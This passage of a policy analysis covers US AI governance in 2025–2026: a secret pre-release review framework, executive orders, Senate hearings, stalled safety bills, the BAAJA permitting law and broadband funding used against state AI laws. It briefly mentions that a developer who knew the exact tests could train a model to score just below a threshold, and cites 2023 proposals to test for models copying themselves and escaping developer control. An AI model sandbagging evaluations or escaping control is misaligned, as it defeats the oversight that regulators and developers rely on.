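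"Licensing in practice" is a fair description of what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June and July 2026. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but that freedom counted for less because it had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market. Still, two temporary interventions within a month do not amount to a system that every developer must go through. It is harder to know whether the phrase fits what came later, because the government has kept its terms secret.

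The legal basis for such a large power is weak. Just Security, a national security law forum, argues that the White House could not lawfully have used Order 14409 to impose mandatory licensing, since the order invokes no statute that would allow it. It adds that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. The administration kept the order voluntary and used export-control law, which gives the Commerce Department power to restrict transfers. Transformer objects that Congress did not design that law to regulate AI models.

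Without a dedicated statute, a developer has no published standard to meet and no obvious way to appeal. Conner does not oppose intervention in principle, and he acknowledges that another administration might also have restricted Mythos. He wants Congress to give presidents a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. He worries about favoritism. In one of his examples, officials could secretly accept the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" before an election and reject its Democratic counterpart. The James Madison Institute, which opposes new regulation, had similarly warned a few weeks before Trump signed the order that any regulatory choke point will eventually become a tool of political power.

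### The secret framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The framework is known to leave out open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who said it "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3. The framework relies on cooperation with American companies, so it can do little about a model that a Chinese company has already put online.

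On August 7, the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the text of the White House's framework for reviewing AI models before release, along with its legal authority and the list of trusted partners. It then sued for the text. On October 30, the government said it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal. The index lists a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Officials withheld it under exemptions for classified information, material that another law keeps secret, and internal deliberations.

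Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Publishing the hacking tests could help attackers, and a developer who knew the exact questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. Those reasons do not justify keeping the rest of the framework secret, such as what a company agrees to when it takes part, how long a review can last and who makes the final decision. A developer could work out before training whether it would have to report under Order 14110.

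A public computing threshold also has weaknesses. Tech Policy Press explains that computing power is easy to measure in advance, but developers can stay just under a threshold, more efficient training makes it less meaningful over time, and adjustments after training can add abilities with too little computing power to cross it. Tech Policy Press therefore recommends using any trigger, public or classified, only as a first screen, followed by tests for dangerous capabilities, checks for later changes to the model, and incident reporting. The government may already be doing some of this, but outsiders cannot check.

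In September the White House added a second voluntary arrangement, the accord with AI companies that Vance praised as an alternative to regulation. The six companies that signed it promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The terms amounted to "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

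### What the executive orders were about

Trump's executive orders roughly show how much attention each part of AI policy received. The administration's AI.gov page, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, lists 11 AI-related orders from his second term up to June 2026. A twelfth, on September 29, made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

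The table puts each order in one category based on the main thing it tells agencies to do, regardless of its title or preamble. "Building" covers construction, power or chips for AI. "Removing rules" covers revoking or blocking rules on AI, including state laws. "Security and risk" covers reducing severe harm from AI models. All other orders are labeled "other".

| Date | Main subject | Category |
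|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | Revocation of Biden policies, including Order 14110 | Removing rules |
| January 23, 2025 | AI dominance and review of Biden's AI policies (Order 14179) | Removing rules |
| April 15, 2025 | Federal purchasing | Other |
| April 23, 2025 | AI education | Other |
| July 23, 2025 | Data-center permits (Order 14318) | Building |
| July 23, 2025 | Exports of American AI | Other |
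| July 23, 2025 | Ideological bias in models the government buys | Other |
| September 30, 2025 | AI for research on childhood cancer | Other |
| November 24, 2025 | The Genesis Mission, a platform for scientific data | Other |
| December 11, 2025 | State AI laws (Order 14365) | Removing rules |
| June 2, 2026 | Cyber defense and early access to models (Order 14409) | Security and risk |
| September 29, 2026 | The term "Super Intelligence" | Other |

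Through September 2026, three of the 12 orders were mainly about removing rules, one was about building and one was about security and risk. Some of the choices behind this count are debatable. Fortune (2025) reported that the Genesis Mission directs the Energy Department to build a digital platform, so a looser definition might count it as building. The website leaves out energy orders that help data centers, such as those on nuclear power in May 2025, and presidential memos, including one on AI and national security from June 2026. Starting the count at the beginning of January 2025 would add Biden's Order 14141 on data centers.

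Counting the items on the list also gives a change of vocabulary the same weight as the end of Order 14110. Still, the list suggests that the White House's AI policy went beyond construction. Removing rules was a separate goal, and it came first. When the White House's *Fact Sheet* on Order 14409 reviewed Trump's record on AI, it described the Action Plan as a call to remove onerous regulations and did not mention data centers.

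### Was oversight displaced?

The Trump administration took two models off the market in June 2026 and delayed a third, whereas Biden's Executive Order 14110 had only required reports. Federal officials were then exercising more control over frontier models than they had under Biden, so the focus on building infrastructure had not permanently pushed AI risk off the White House's agenda. The administration imposed these restrictions while continuing to promote data centers.

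Trump abolished the existing binding rules on AI safety in January 2025 and put no general ones in their place. In late 2026, developers had no standing federal duty to test frontier models or report on them, but they had reason to fear that officials would step in without warning. Axios' *AI+ Government* called this a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies without clear rules. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that by the end of June some people in the industry were longing for Biden-style regulation. An expert quoted in Hendrix's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) saw "further evidence of the need for a regulatory system".

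The repeal may have made the improvising worse. If the reporting duties had stayed in force, officials might have learned about Mythos while Anthropic was still training it, and they would have had an established way to obtain test results. This is uncertain because the duties applied only above a threshold of computing power, which a model might not reach. The repeal is also weak evidence about the effects of the building agenda, since Trump had promised it before that agenda took shape.

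The events of 2026 fit Kingdon's account of how problems reach the top of a government's agenda. A model with alarming abilities drew attention to a risk, and officials responded with the tools they already had. The White House had opposed AI regulation for more than a year and had no tested procedure for reviewing a model, so it used export controls.

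## What did Congress spend its time on?

Congress talked about AI risk from 2023 onward but never passed a law on it. In autumn 2026, neither chamber held a floor vote on an AI safety bill, but both voted on who should pay for data centers' electricity and then passed the biggest overhaul of federal permitting in decades. It is harder to show that this work kept safety bills off the floor.

### Sam Altman's two hearings

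Altman testified on May 16, 2023 at "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence", a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, which Senator Blumenthal chaired. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would write, Altman proposed three measures. A new agency would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could revoke licenses. The government would set safety standards, with tests for dangerous abilities such as a model copying itself and escaping its developer's control. Independent experts would audit the companies.

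The other two witnesses wanted different kinds of regulation. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, favored a safety review like the one for new drugs. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself.

On May 8, 2025, Altman testified before the full Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. The hearing was titled "Winning the AI Race: Strengthening U.S. Capabilities in Computing and Innovation". The other witnesses were Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD; Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power; and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft. All four witnesses represented companies that sell AI or the means to run it. Altman told the senators that the cost of AI would eventually converge with the cost of energy.

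Cruz asked how harmful it would be for the United States to follow the European Union into a heavy-handed system of prior approval. Altman said it would be "disastrous", but that a single light-touch federal framework would be fine.

Altman's position had changed, but less than the two answers suggest. His 2023 proposal covered only the most capable systems, whereas Cruz asked about a broad and burdensome scheme. Still, a license that an agency can refuse or withdraw is a form of prior approval, and Altman did not offer the senators a narrower version of it in 2025. OpenAI also had more to lose from delay by then, because in January 2025 it had announced Stargate, a plan with several partners to invest up to $500 billion in data centers.

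Democrats controlled the Senate in 2023 and Republicans controlled it in 2025, so the two hearings are not a clean before-and-after comparison. A judiciary subcommittee under Blumenthal was more likely to ask about rules than a commerce committee under Cruz, regardless of what was happening with data centers. Still, the hearings show that by 2025 a Senate committee could question the head of OpenAI for hours mainly about computing power, with safety as a side issue.

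### Counting hearings and bills

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical report, counted 181 AI-related federal bills in 2023, up from 88 in 2022. Such counts are a poor measure of Congress's attention to safety because they include bills to fund AI research as well as bills to license AI models. The total could keep rising while the number of safety bills fell.

The titles of prominent hearings offer a rough guide to what each committee discussed:

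| Date | Committee | Title |
|---|---|---|
| May 16, 2023 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law | Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence |
| July 25, 2023 | Same subcommittee | Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation |
| September 12, 2023 | Same subcommittee | Oversight of A.I.: Legislating on Artificial Intelligence |
| September 17, 2024 | Same subcommittee | Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives |
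| April 9, 2025 | House Energy and Commerce | Converting Energy into Intelligence |
| May 8, 2025 | Senate Commerce | Winning the AI Race |
| May 21, 2025 | House Energy and Commerce subcommittee on commerce, manufacturing and trade | AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership |
| September 16, 2025 | Senate Judiciary subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism | Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots |

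These eight hearings are not a random sample, and the last was held well before the votes of 2026. But the pattern fits the research on committees by Jones, Baumgartner and Talbert. The judiciary subcommittees asked about harm in both periods, while the energy and commerce committees asked about power, computing and competition. The main change in 2025 was in which committees held the most prominent hearings.

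The judiciary hearings also changed subject. In September 2025 the witnesses included parents whose teenage children had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. This harm is serious but different from those that licensing was meant to prevent, such as an AI model helping someone build a biological weapon. Some of the attention that frontier models lost may therefore have gone to child safety rather than to data centers.

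Congress's attention to AI did not lead to laws in the earlier period either. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" in autumn 2023, one of them partly about doomsday scenarios. In May 2024, he and three colleagues published a roadmap that recommended raising federal spending on non-defense AI research to $32 billion a year but left safety rules for the committees to work out.

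### The safety bills that stalled

Several bills would have addressed the concerns of 2023 in law. The table lists the most relevant. One of the listed bills would have imposed no duty on developers but given the government's testing body a statutory basis.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would have done | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (2023) | John Thune (R), Amy Klobuchar (D) | Made companies assess and report the risks of AI in high-stakes uses | Approved in committee, July 2024 |
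| Future of AI Innovation Act (2024) | Maria Cantwell (D), Todd Young (R) | Established the AI Safety Institute in law | Approved in committee, July 2024 |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | Mitt Romney (R), Jack Reed (D) | Created an office to review frontier models for weapons and cyber risks | Introduced in December 2024, weeks before that Congress ended |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | Required developers to put advanced models through an Energy Department evaluation program, with fines of at least $1 million a day for deploying them without complying | No floor vote |
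| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Dick Durbin (D), Josh Hawley (R) | Let people sue AI developers for defective products | No floor vote |

The bills of 2023 and 2024 expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. Democrats controlled the Senate floor until then and did not bring any of them to a vote, so Republican enthusiasm for data centers cannot explain why they failed.

Safety bills faced more obstacles in 2025. The White House opposed new rules. Cruz, whose Commerce Committee handles most bills on AI testing, wanted to waive existing rules for AI companies rather than write new ones. Republican leaders also tended to want any federal framework to override state AI laws, which most Democrats refused to accept. Even without these problems, a safety bill would have needed 60 votes in the Senate. St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*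 that Congress was still divided on AI regulation in September 2026 and that no vote was expected soon.

Congress was able to pass AI legislation. In April 2025 the House voted 409 to 2 for the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and Trump signed it in May. The law has two advantages over a bill on model testing: voters immediately understand the harm it addresses, and it imposes no requirements on companies that train frontier models.

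On July 31, 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee approved the first two bills in the table, and the Senate Energy Committee approved a permitting bill by 15 votes to 4. None of the three reached the Senate floor that year. By December 2026, Congress had passed a different permitting bill but none of the safety proposals.

Some of the same people worked on both efforts. Thune gained control of the Senate's schedule when he became majority leader in January 2025. In September 2026 he used it for a bill on electricity costs rather than one like the accountability bill he had once sponsored. Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican who had cosponsored Thune's bill, wrote the permitting law with three others. This does not show that either senator traded one cause for the other. Business lobbies, labor unions and energy companies also backed permitting.

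### The Ratepayer Protection Act

By late summer 2026, voters were worried about data centers, especially their effect on electricity bills. The Associated Press' *Data center bill falls short in Senate* (2026) reported that a majority of Americans were extremely or very concerned about data centers' effect on power prices or local water supplies, and that about six in ten supported limiting how many new ones companies could build.

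The House responded on September 16 by passing the Ratepayer Protection Act 417 to 3. Republican leaders used a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, as CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs* explains. The procedure limits debate to 40 minutes and normally rules out floor amendments. The vote therefore took very little of the House's time, and nobody could have used it to propose a safety rule.

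The House's ratepayer protection bill told utility regulators to consider a federal standard under which large power customers would pay for the grid upgrades needed to serve them, but it did not require data centers to pay anything. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" a change already under way, because more states were adopting special rates for large customers (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

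Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the Senate Energy Committee, stopped a Republican attempt to pass the bill quickly. He said the bill did not go far enough and offered an alternative, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*. His bill would have directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power transmission, to write binding rules.

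Republicans tried again on September 30, in one of the Senate's last votes before the midterm elections. The bill got 57 of the 60 votes it needed. Schumer called it "a fraud, plain and simple" and complained that Republicans wanted payment to be optional. Election tactics mattered too, because the bill's sponsor, Jon Husted of Ohio, was in a close race, and the Associated Press reported that Democrats knew passage could help him. His Democratic opponent's campaign ads called him the "face of data centers".

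Both parties accepted that the problem with data centers was their cost to other customers. They argued only about how strictly to make data centers pay, and each tried to be tougher than the other. The debate had narrowed much as the one before the Gulf War did in Entman's example.

Neither chamber was short of time, however. The House had left in mid-September and canceled nearly two weeks of votes so that members could campaign, and both chambers expected to be away for all of October. Congressional leaders could have scheduled a debate on AI safety in those weeks without giving up the electricity bill, but they had no safety bill that they wanted to bring to a vote.

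### The permitting law

On the day the Ratepayer Protection Act failed, Heinrich was promoting a much larger bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which he had written with Capito, Mike Lee of Utah and Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island. The four were the senior Republican and Democrat on each of the Senate's energy and environment committees. Neither committee would normally handle AI testing or liability.

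BAAJA started as S. 5653, but the Senate inserted its text into H.R. 2347, a tax bill that the House had already passed. The House Rules Committee's *Senate amendment to H.R. 2347* (2026) lists the combined bill under BAAJA's name. The combined bill keeps the original tax provision, which exempts certain damages for sexual abuse from income tax, alongside the unrelated rules on pipelines and power lines.

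The law's main provisions concern environmental and energy permits, according to LegiList's page *HR 2347*. The law limits which federal actions trigger a review under the National Environmental Policy Act and exempts more types of projects. It narrows reviews under the Clean Water Act, shortens deadlines related to endangered species, and requires historic preservation reviews for fewer projects. It also removes permit requirements for some oil and gas drilling and speeds up renewable, geothermal, hydropower and nuclear projects.

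Supporters of clean energy liked the bill mainly for its transmission provisions. The bill's sponsors wanted to give FERC more authority to approve major interstate power lines and let it process applications while states did their own reviews, according to a fact sheet from the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, *Heinrich Outlines How Bipartisan American Affordability & Jobs Act Will Deliver*. They also wanted grid operators to plan for future demand and to use automated systems to connect new power plants sooner.

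BAAJA replaced September's optional standard for data centers with a mandatory one. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) explains that federal regulators would have to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. States could use the revenue to lower other customers' rates, and utilities would have to report their electricity sales to data centers separately.

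The consultancy Grid Strategies estimated that under the law, data centers would pay about $55 billion toward transmission over ten years, $35 billion more than under current policy (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026, *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*). The philanthropic organization Arnold Ventures supported the paper. The estimate depends on how regulators write the rules and how many data centers companies build.

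Most of BAAJA's text is not about AI, but Blum (2026) argues in *Congress approves milestone legislation* that it is "very much a data center bill" because electricity is the biggest obstacle to building AI infrastructure. The bill also creates a program to give local governments technical advice about data centers.

The votes on both bills were as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
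| September 16 | House passes the Ratepayer Protection Act | 417–3 |
| September 30 | Senate fails to advance the Ratepayer Protection Act | 57–43 (60 needed) |
| November 10 | Senate agrees to take up H.R. 2347 | 62–21 |
| November 18 | Senate votes to end debate on H.R. 2347 | 65–31 (60 needed) |
| November 19 | Senate passes H.R. 2347 with BAAJA's text | 62–33 |
| December 1 | House accepts the Senate's version | 249–176 |

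Trump signed the law on December 3, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026).

### Why BAAJA passed and who opposed it

In the Senate, 47 Republicans, 14 Democrats and the independent Angus King voted for final passage, according to Bommarito Consulting's *BAAJA Passes the Senate, 62–33* (2026). The previous day's vote to end debate was harder to win, and Republicans could not win it alone.

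That gave Democrats bargaining power, which got them mandatory payments from data centers. In August, Heinrich had released a data-center energy plan that he meant to push if his party retook the Senate (Siegel, 2026, *Heinrich releases data center energy plan*). Less than two months later, he had Republican cosponsors for a bill that made data centers pay. Supporters also had a reason to hurry after the midterms, since any version of the bill was less likely to pass once Democrats took control.

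Democrats were still divided. *Permitting reform bill heads to House as Democratic divisions persist* (DiGangi, 2026) reported that some objected to the changes to environmental law and to state and tribal authority, while others thought no better deal was possible under a Republican president. In the House, 46 Democrats voted for the bill and most voted against it. Environmental groups feared that it would help companies build gas-powered data centers. They also said it favored the AI industry, as Chow (2026) reported in *Congress’s Permitting Bill Is a ‘Massive Giveaway’*.

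Hawley and Blumenthal, the two senators who had worked longest on licensing AI models, both voted against final passage. Hawley attributed his vote to landowners' rights rather than AI safety. He objected to the threat that transmission developers would take farmers' land and complained that the Senate had not voted on his amendments to protect landowners. Blumenthal had supported the bill in an earlier procedural vote on November 16, and Bommarito Consulting warns that such a switch does not reveal a motive.

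Two other senators also explained their opposition without mentioning AI models. Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada cited tribal sovereignty, and Raphael Warnock of Georgia cited clean air and water, local input on data centers and the lack of an amendment process.

Senators also disputed where data centers could be built. *BAAJA backers admit permitting bill will speed data center construction* (Groetzinger, 2026) reports that two Oregon Democrats, Ron Wyden and Jeff Merkley, held up a vote on November 18 during an effort to keep data centers off public lands. The restrictions they sought would have applied equally to a site that trained a frontier model and one that stored photographs.

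### No safety condition, and a possible exemption

Neither the summary on LegiList nor the sponsors' fact sheet lists any requirement to test AI models, protect their weights or report on their abilities. Summaries can leave out minor provisions, but such a requirement would be a major change in federal AI policy, and the sponsors would have had good reason to advertise it.

The requirement that utilities report their sales to data centers comes closest to Biden's Order 14110, which tracked computing power. But electricity sales are a much weaker guide than computing power to what models a site could train. A data center can use the same amount of power to train a new model, run an old one or stream films.

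Even the payment rule could soon cover fewer data centers. On December 3, the day Trump signed BAAJA, the Senate passed a follow-up bill, S. 5848, by unanimous consent. It would exempt data centers that mainly provide internet access, telecommunications or related services from paying for some grid upgrades, according to *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (Johnson, 2026). The environmental law group Earthjustice thinks the exemption might also cover cloud computing and the data centers that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, though it says the effect is uncertain. Earthjustice's political arm opposed BAAJA, so this may be a worst-case reading. If that reading is right, many AI companies would escape the main duty Congress had just placed on them. As of December 5, the House was expected to vote the following week, and the bill needed a two-thirds majority to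 pass.

### Did electricity costs replace AI rules?

Before the midterms, electricity costs took the place on the floor that an AI bill might have had. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that some people were warning of an existential threat from AI, but that the only action Congress could plausibly take before the elections was a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs.

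That is substitution in a weak sense. There is little evidence for the stronger claim that the electricity measures relieved pressure for safety rules. Husted said that passing his bill was the only way to show voters before the election "whose side you're on", but he was talking about who pays for power and the grid. Heinrich likewise presented BAAJA as a way to make data centers pay their share. Neither man claimed in these statements to have dealt with dangerous models.

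Nothing in the public explanations of the BAAJA votes indicates that negotiators gave up a safety provision to get the deal. Hawley and Blumenthal voted against the permitting law, so they did not accept it as a settlement of their concerns about AI. Whether a licensing or testing bill finds fewer supporters in 2027 will be better evidence of the law's effect on safety regulation than the November votes.

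Crowding out is a little more plausible for November than for September, because the Senate spent much of a short post-election session on BAAJA and held several votes on it. A safety bill would have had to compete for those days, but it would also have needed 60 senators, a willing majority leader and probably an agreement on state laws. Safety advocates had none of these when the calendar was emptier. The permitting bill had most of what the safety bills lacked, including sponsors who led the relevant committees and something each party badly wanted.

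## How was infrastructure money used against state AI laws?

Congress passed no AI safety rules of its own, but some Republican leaders, and later the White House, tried to stop states from enforcing theirs. Their main method was to threaten states that regulated AI with the loss of some of their money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program. Congress created the program in 2021 with $42.45 billion for states to extend broadband networks.

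### The ten-year moratorium

On May 22, 2025, the House passed the Republican budget bill 215 to 214. One section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to bring AI into federal computer systems. The same section barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing almost any law that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The ban exempted general laws that treat AI like any other technology and laws that make AI easier to deploy. The bill contained no federal safety rule to replace the state ones.

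Senate procedure led Republicans to tie the moratorium to broadband funding. They were using budget reconciliation to avoid the 60-vote threshold, and the Byrd rule lets any senator object to a reconciliation provision whose budgetary effect is merely incidental to its policy. A plain ban on enforcing state laws would probably have failed that test, but a condition on federal spending might pass. In June, Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on BEAD money and proposed adding $500 million to the program for AI infrastructure.

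Senators then argued over how much money a state would risk by keeping its AI laws. Cruz said states would risk only the new $500 million, and he revised the text after the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, asked for clearer wording. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, replied that the new text still put the original $42.45 billion at risk. Critics feared that the Commerce Department could withdraw an old grant and award it again on the new terms. The original fund was about 85 times the size of the new one, so a state could see the proposal as either a modest offer or a serious threat.

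Forty attorneys general from both parties opposed the House version, and 17 Republican governors asked the Senate to drop the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn is a Republican from Tennessee, which protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices. She negotiated a five-year version with exemptions for such laws, then abandoned it a day later. Early on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment removing the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

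That count overstates support for state regulation. Cruz himself voted for removal after his deal with Blackburn collapsed, and Republicans tried again that autumn to pass a ban by attaching it to the annual defense bill, but failed.

### Order 14365

The AI Action Plan, published three weeks after the Senate vote, revived the idea in a milder form. The text archived by AGORA tells agencies with AI-related grant programs to limit a state's funding if its AI rules "may hinder the effectiveness of that funding or award", so the rules have to get in the way of the grant itself. The plan also says that Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws".

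President Trump dropped that limit in Order 14365, which he signed on December 11, 2025. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the test is whether a state law conflicts with a policy of global AI dominance through "a minimally burdensome national policy framework". The order gives several agencies a part:

- The Justice Department forms a task force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws.
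- The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state laws. It must include any that require models to alter truthful outputs, and any that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution.
- The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which runs BEAD, bars states with such laws from "non-deployment funds", meaning BEAD money left over after the planned networks.
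- Other agencies consider withholding discretionary grants unless a state agrees not to enforce its AI law while the grant runs.
- The Federal Communications Commission considers a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws about model outputs.

The order "does not itself preempt state laws" (VanDruff and Gorecki, 2025, *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws*), so states can keep enforcing them unless a court or Congress intervenes.

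Trump also told his advisers to draft a national law for Congress and exempted some subjects from it. The child-safety exemption covers only the draft law, not the lawsuits or the list of onerous laws, although ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) describes child safety as carved out of the preemption effort. State laws on data-center infrastructure are also exempt, apart from general permitting reforms. The White House was therefore willing to leave states much of their power over data centers while trying to curb their regulation of AI models, which is an odd choice if the order's main purpose was faster construction.

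### Broadband money on hold

NTIA postponed its notice five days before it was due on March 11, 2026, saying it needed time to review comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). On June 30 NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee that there was still "no final decision" on linking the funding to state AI laws. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reports that Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, objected that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI". Matsui cosponsors a bill to repeal the order.

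About $21 billion of the program's budget remains, partly because the Trump administration rewrote the rules in 2025 to favor the cheapest technology over fiber-optic cable. In September 2026 NTIA said it would spend some of the remainder on a new round of bidding, for homes and businesses the first round missed. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) notes that later guidance must still specify which states' AI laws disqualify them.

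The new round reduces and delays the threat. Michael Santorelli of New York Law School estimated that the round could cost between $5.6 billion and $9.3 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). That would leave roughly $12 billion to $15 billion subject to the AI condition. NTIA wants a better idea of the cost before it issues more guidance. Its deadlines for the round add up to 277 days, so if it waits for the final plans, states may not learn which of them are barred until June 2027.

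The hold affects every state, including those with no AI laws. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) reports that in March three Republican senators, Deb Fischer, Jerry Moran and Susan Collins, urged NTIA to run another round. Fischer has since asked for the rest of the money to go to uses such as farm technology. This is a weakness of using broadband money to pressure states, because rural states want the money badly and many of them elect Republicans.

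California's response to a different BEAD condition suggests that a state with an AI law could take the money, keep the law and leave the conflict to a court. NTIA requires states not to enforce net neutrality laws, which stop internet providers from favoring some traffic, against companies that receive BEAD money. In November 2026 California accepted $1.4 billion but said it still wanted to enforce its net neutrality law (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). Two days later, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reported that the agency had not changed its position.

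### Lawsuits and the Federal Trade Commission

The Justice Department set up its task force in a memo dated January 9, 2026, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. LawAI, a legal research institute, expected the task force to rely partly on the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine under which courts strike down state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it excessively. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

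In August 2026 the Justice Department supported xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude images of real people. It filed a statement of interest, a document that lets the government give its views in someone else's case. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) stresses that Elon Musk owns xAI. The Minnesota law does not concern catastrophic risk or broadband.

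The FTC issued its statement as a proposal on July 1, 2026, almost four months late, according to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* in Tech Policy Press. Under the proposal, the agency would pursue AI companies that secretly distort their models' outputs toward ideological or other goals. The agency argues that federal law may "impliedly" preempt state laws that force companies into such distortion. Miller and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns*, reported doubts even among supporters of preemption. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a group that generally opposes technology regulation, had already warned in *The FTC’s AI Preemption Authority is Limited* (2026) that the agency has little power to override state law.

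The order's main example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. Colorado replaced that law with a narrower one weeks before the original was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. The FTC's proposal suggests that federal law may preempt even the replacement, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The federal campaign may not have caused Colorado's change, because legislators had postponed the original law months before Trump signed the order. The original law also dealt with decisions such as hiring and lending, not with severe harm from frontier models.

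### What the Constitution allows

Congress can offer states money on terms that it could not simply impose. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld 5 percent of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. The Court set several requirements:

- The spending must serve the general welfare.
- Congress must state the condition unambiguously, so that states know what they are accepting.
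- The condition must relate to the purpose of the federal program.
- It must not require states to do anything unconstitutional.

The Court added that an offer could be so generous, or its withdrawal so painful, that pressure becomes compulsion. It first found such compulsion in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). The Affordable Care Act threatened to withhold all Medicaid funding from states that refused to expand the program. That funding exceeded 10 percent of the average state's budget, whereas South Dakota stood to lose less than half of 1 percent of its budget in *Dole*.

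BEAD is much closer to the highway case. California's entire $1.4 billion grant is less than half of 1 percent of the state's annual budget, which is more than $300 billion. The share is higher in a smaller state such as Louisiana, but still under 3 percent of a year's budget. Louisiana's plan for its allocation came to about $1.36 billion, according to Cooley's *GAO Opinion Complicates NTIA’s BEAD ‘Benefit of the Bargain’ Rule* (2025). A coercion claim would be stronger if many agencies cut off grants at once, as the order invites them to consider.

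States have better arguments on clarity and relevance. They joined BEAD and planned their networks years before anyone mentioned AI laws, and the Court has said that Congress may not surprise states with conditions after they accept. On relevance, Trump told NTIA to explain how a "fragmented State regulatory landscape for AI" undermines broadband projects, which an expert quoted by longform.social read as an attempt to satisfy the Court's test. The connection is easy to see for a law about AI that manages networks, but much harder to see for a law that makes a developer in San Francisco publish a safety plan, because the plan does not affect the cost of laying cable in a rural county.

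The most serious problem is that Congress did not write this condition. *Dole* and *NFIB* were about terms in statutes, and an agency can add its own terms only if a statute lets it. Order 14365 cites two subsections of the BEAD law and applies the ban only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) argue that Congress already specified how states may use the money. In its *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice* (2025), NTIA accused the Biden administration of adding "non-statutory burdens" to BEAD, and a state could make the same complaint about the AI condition. A court might also consider that the Senate rejected a similar condition 99 to 1.

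Cruz's proposal would have been easier to defend in court because Congress itself would have enacted it and, if he was right about its scope, states would have risked losing only new money meant for AI infrastructure.

### The state laws that passed anyway

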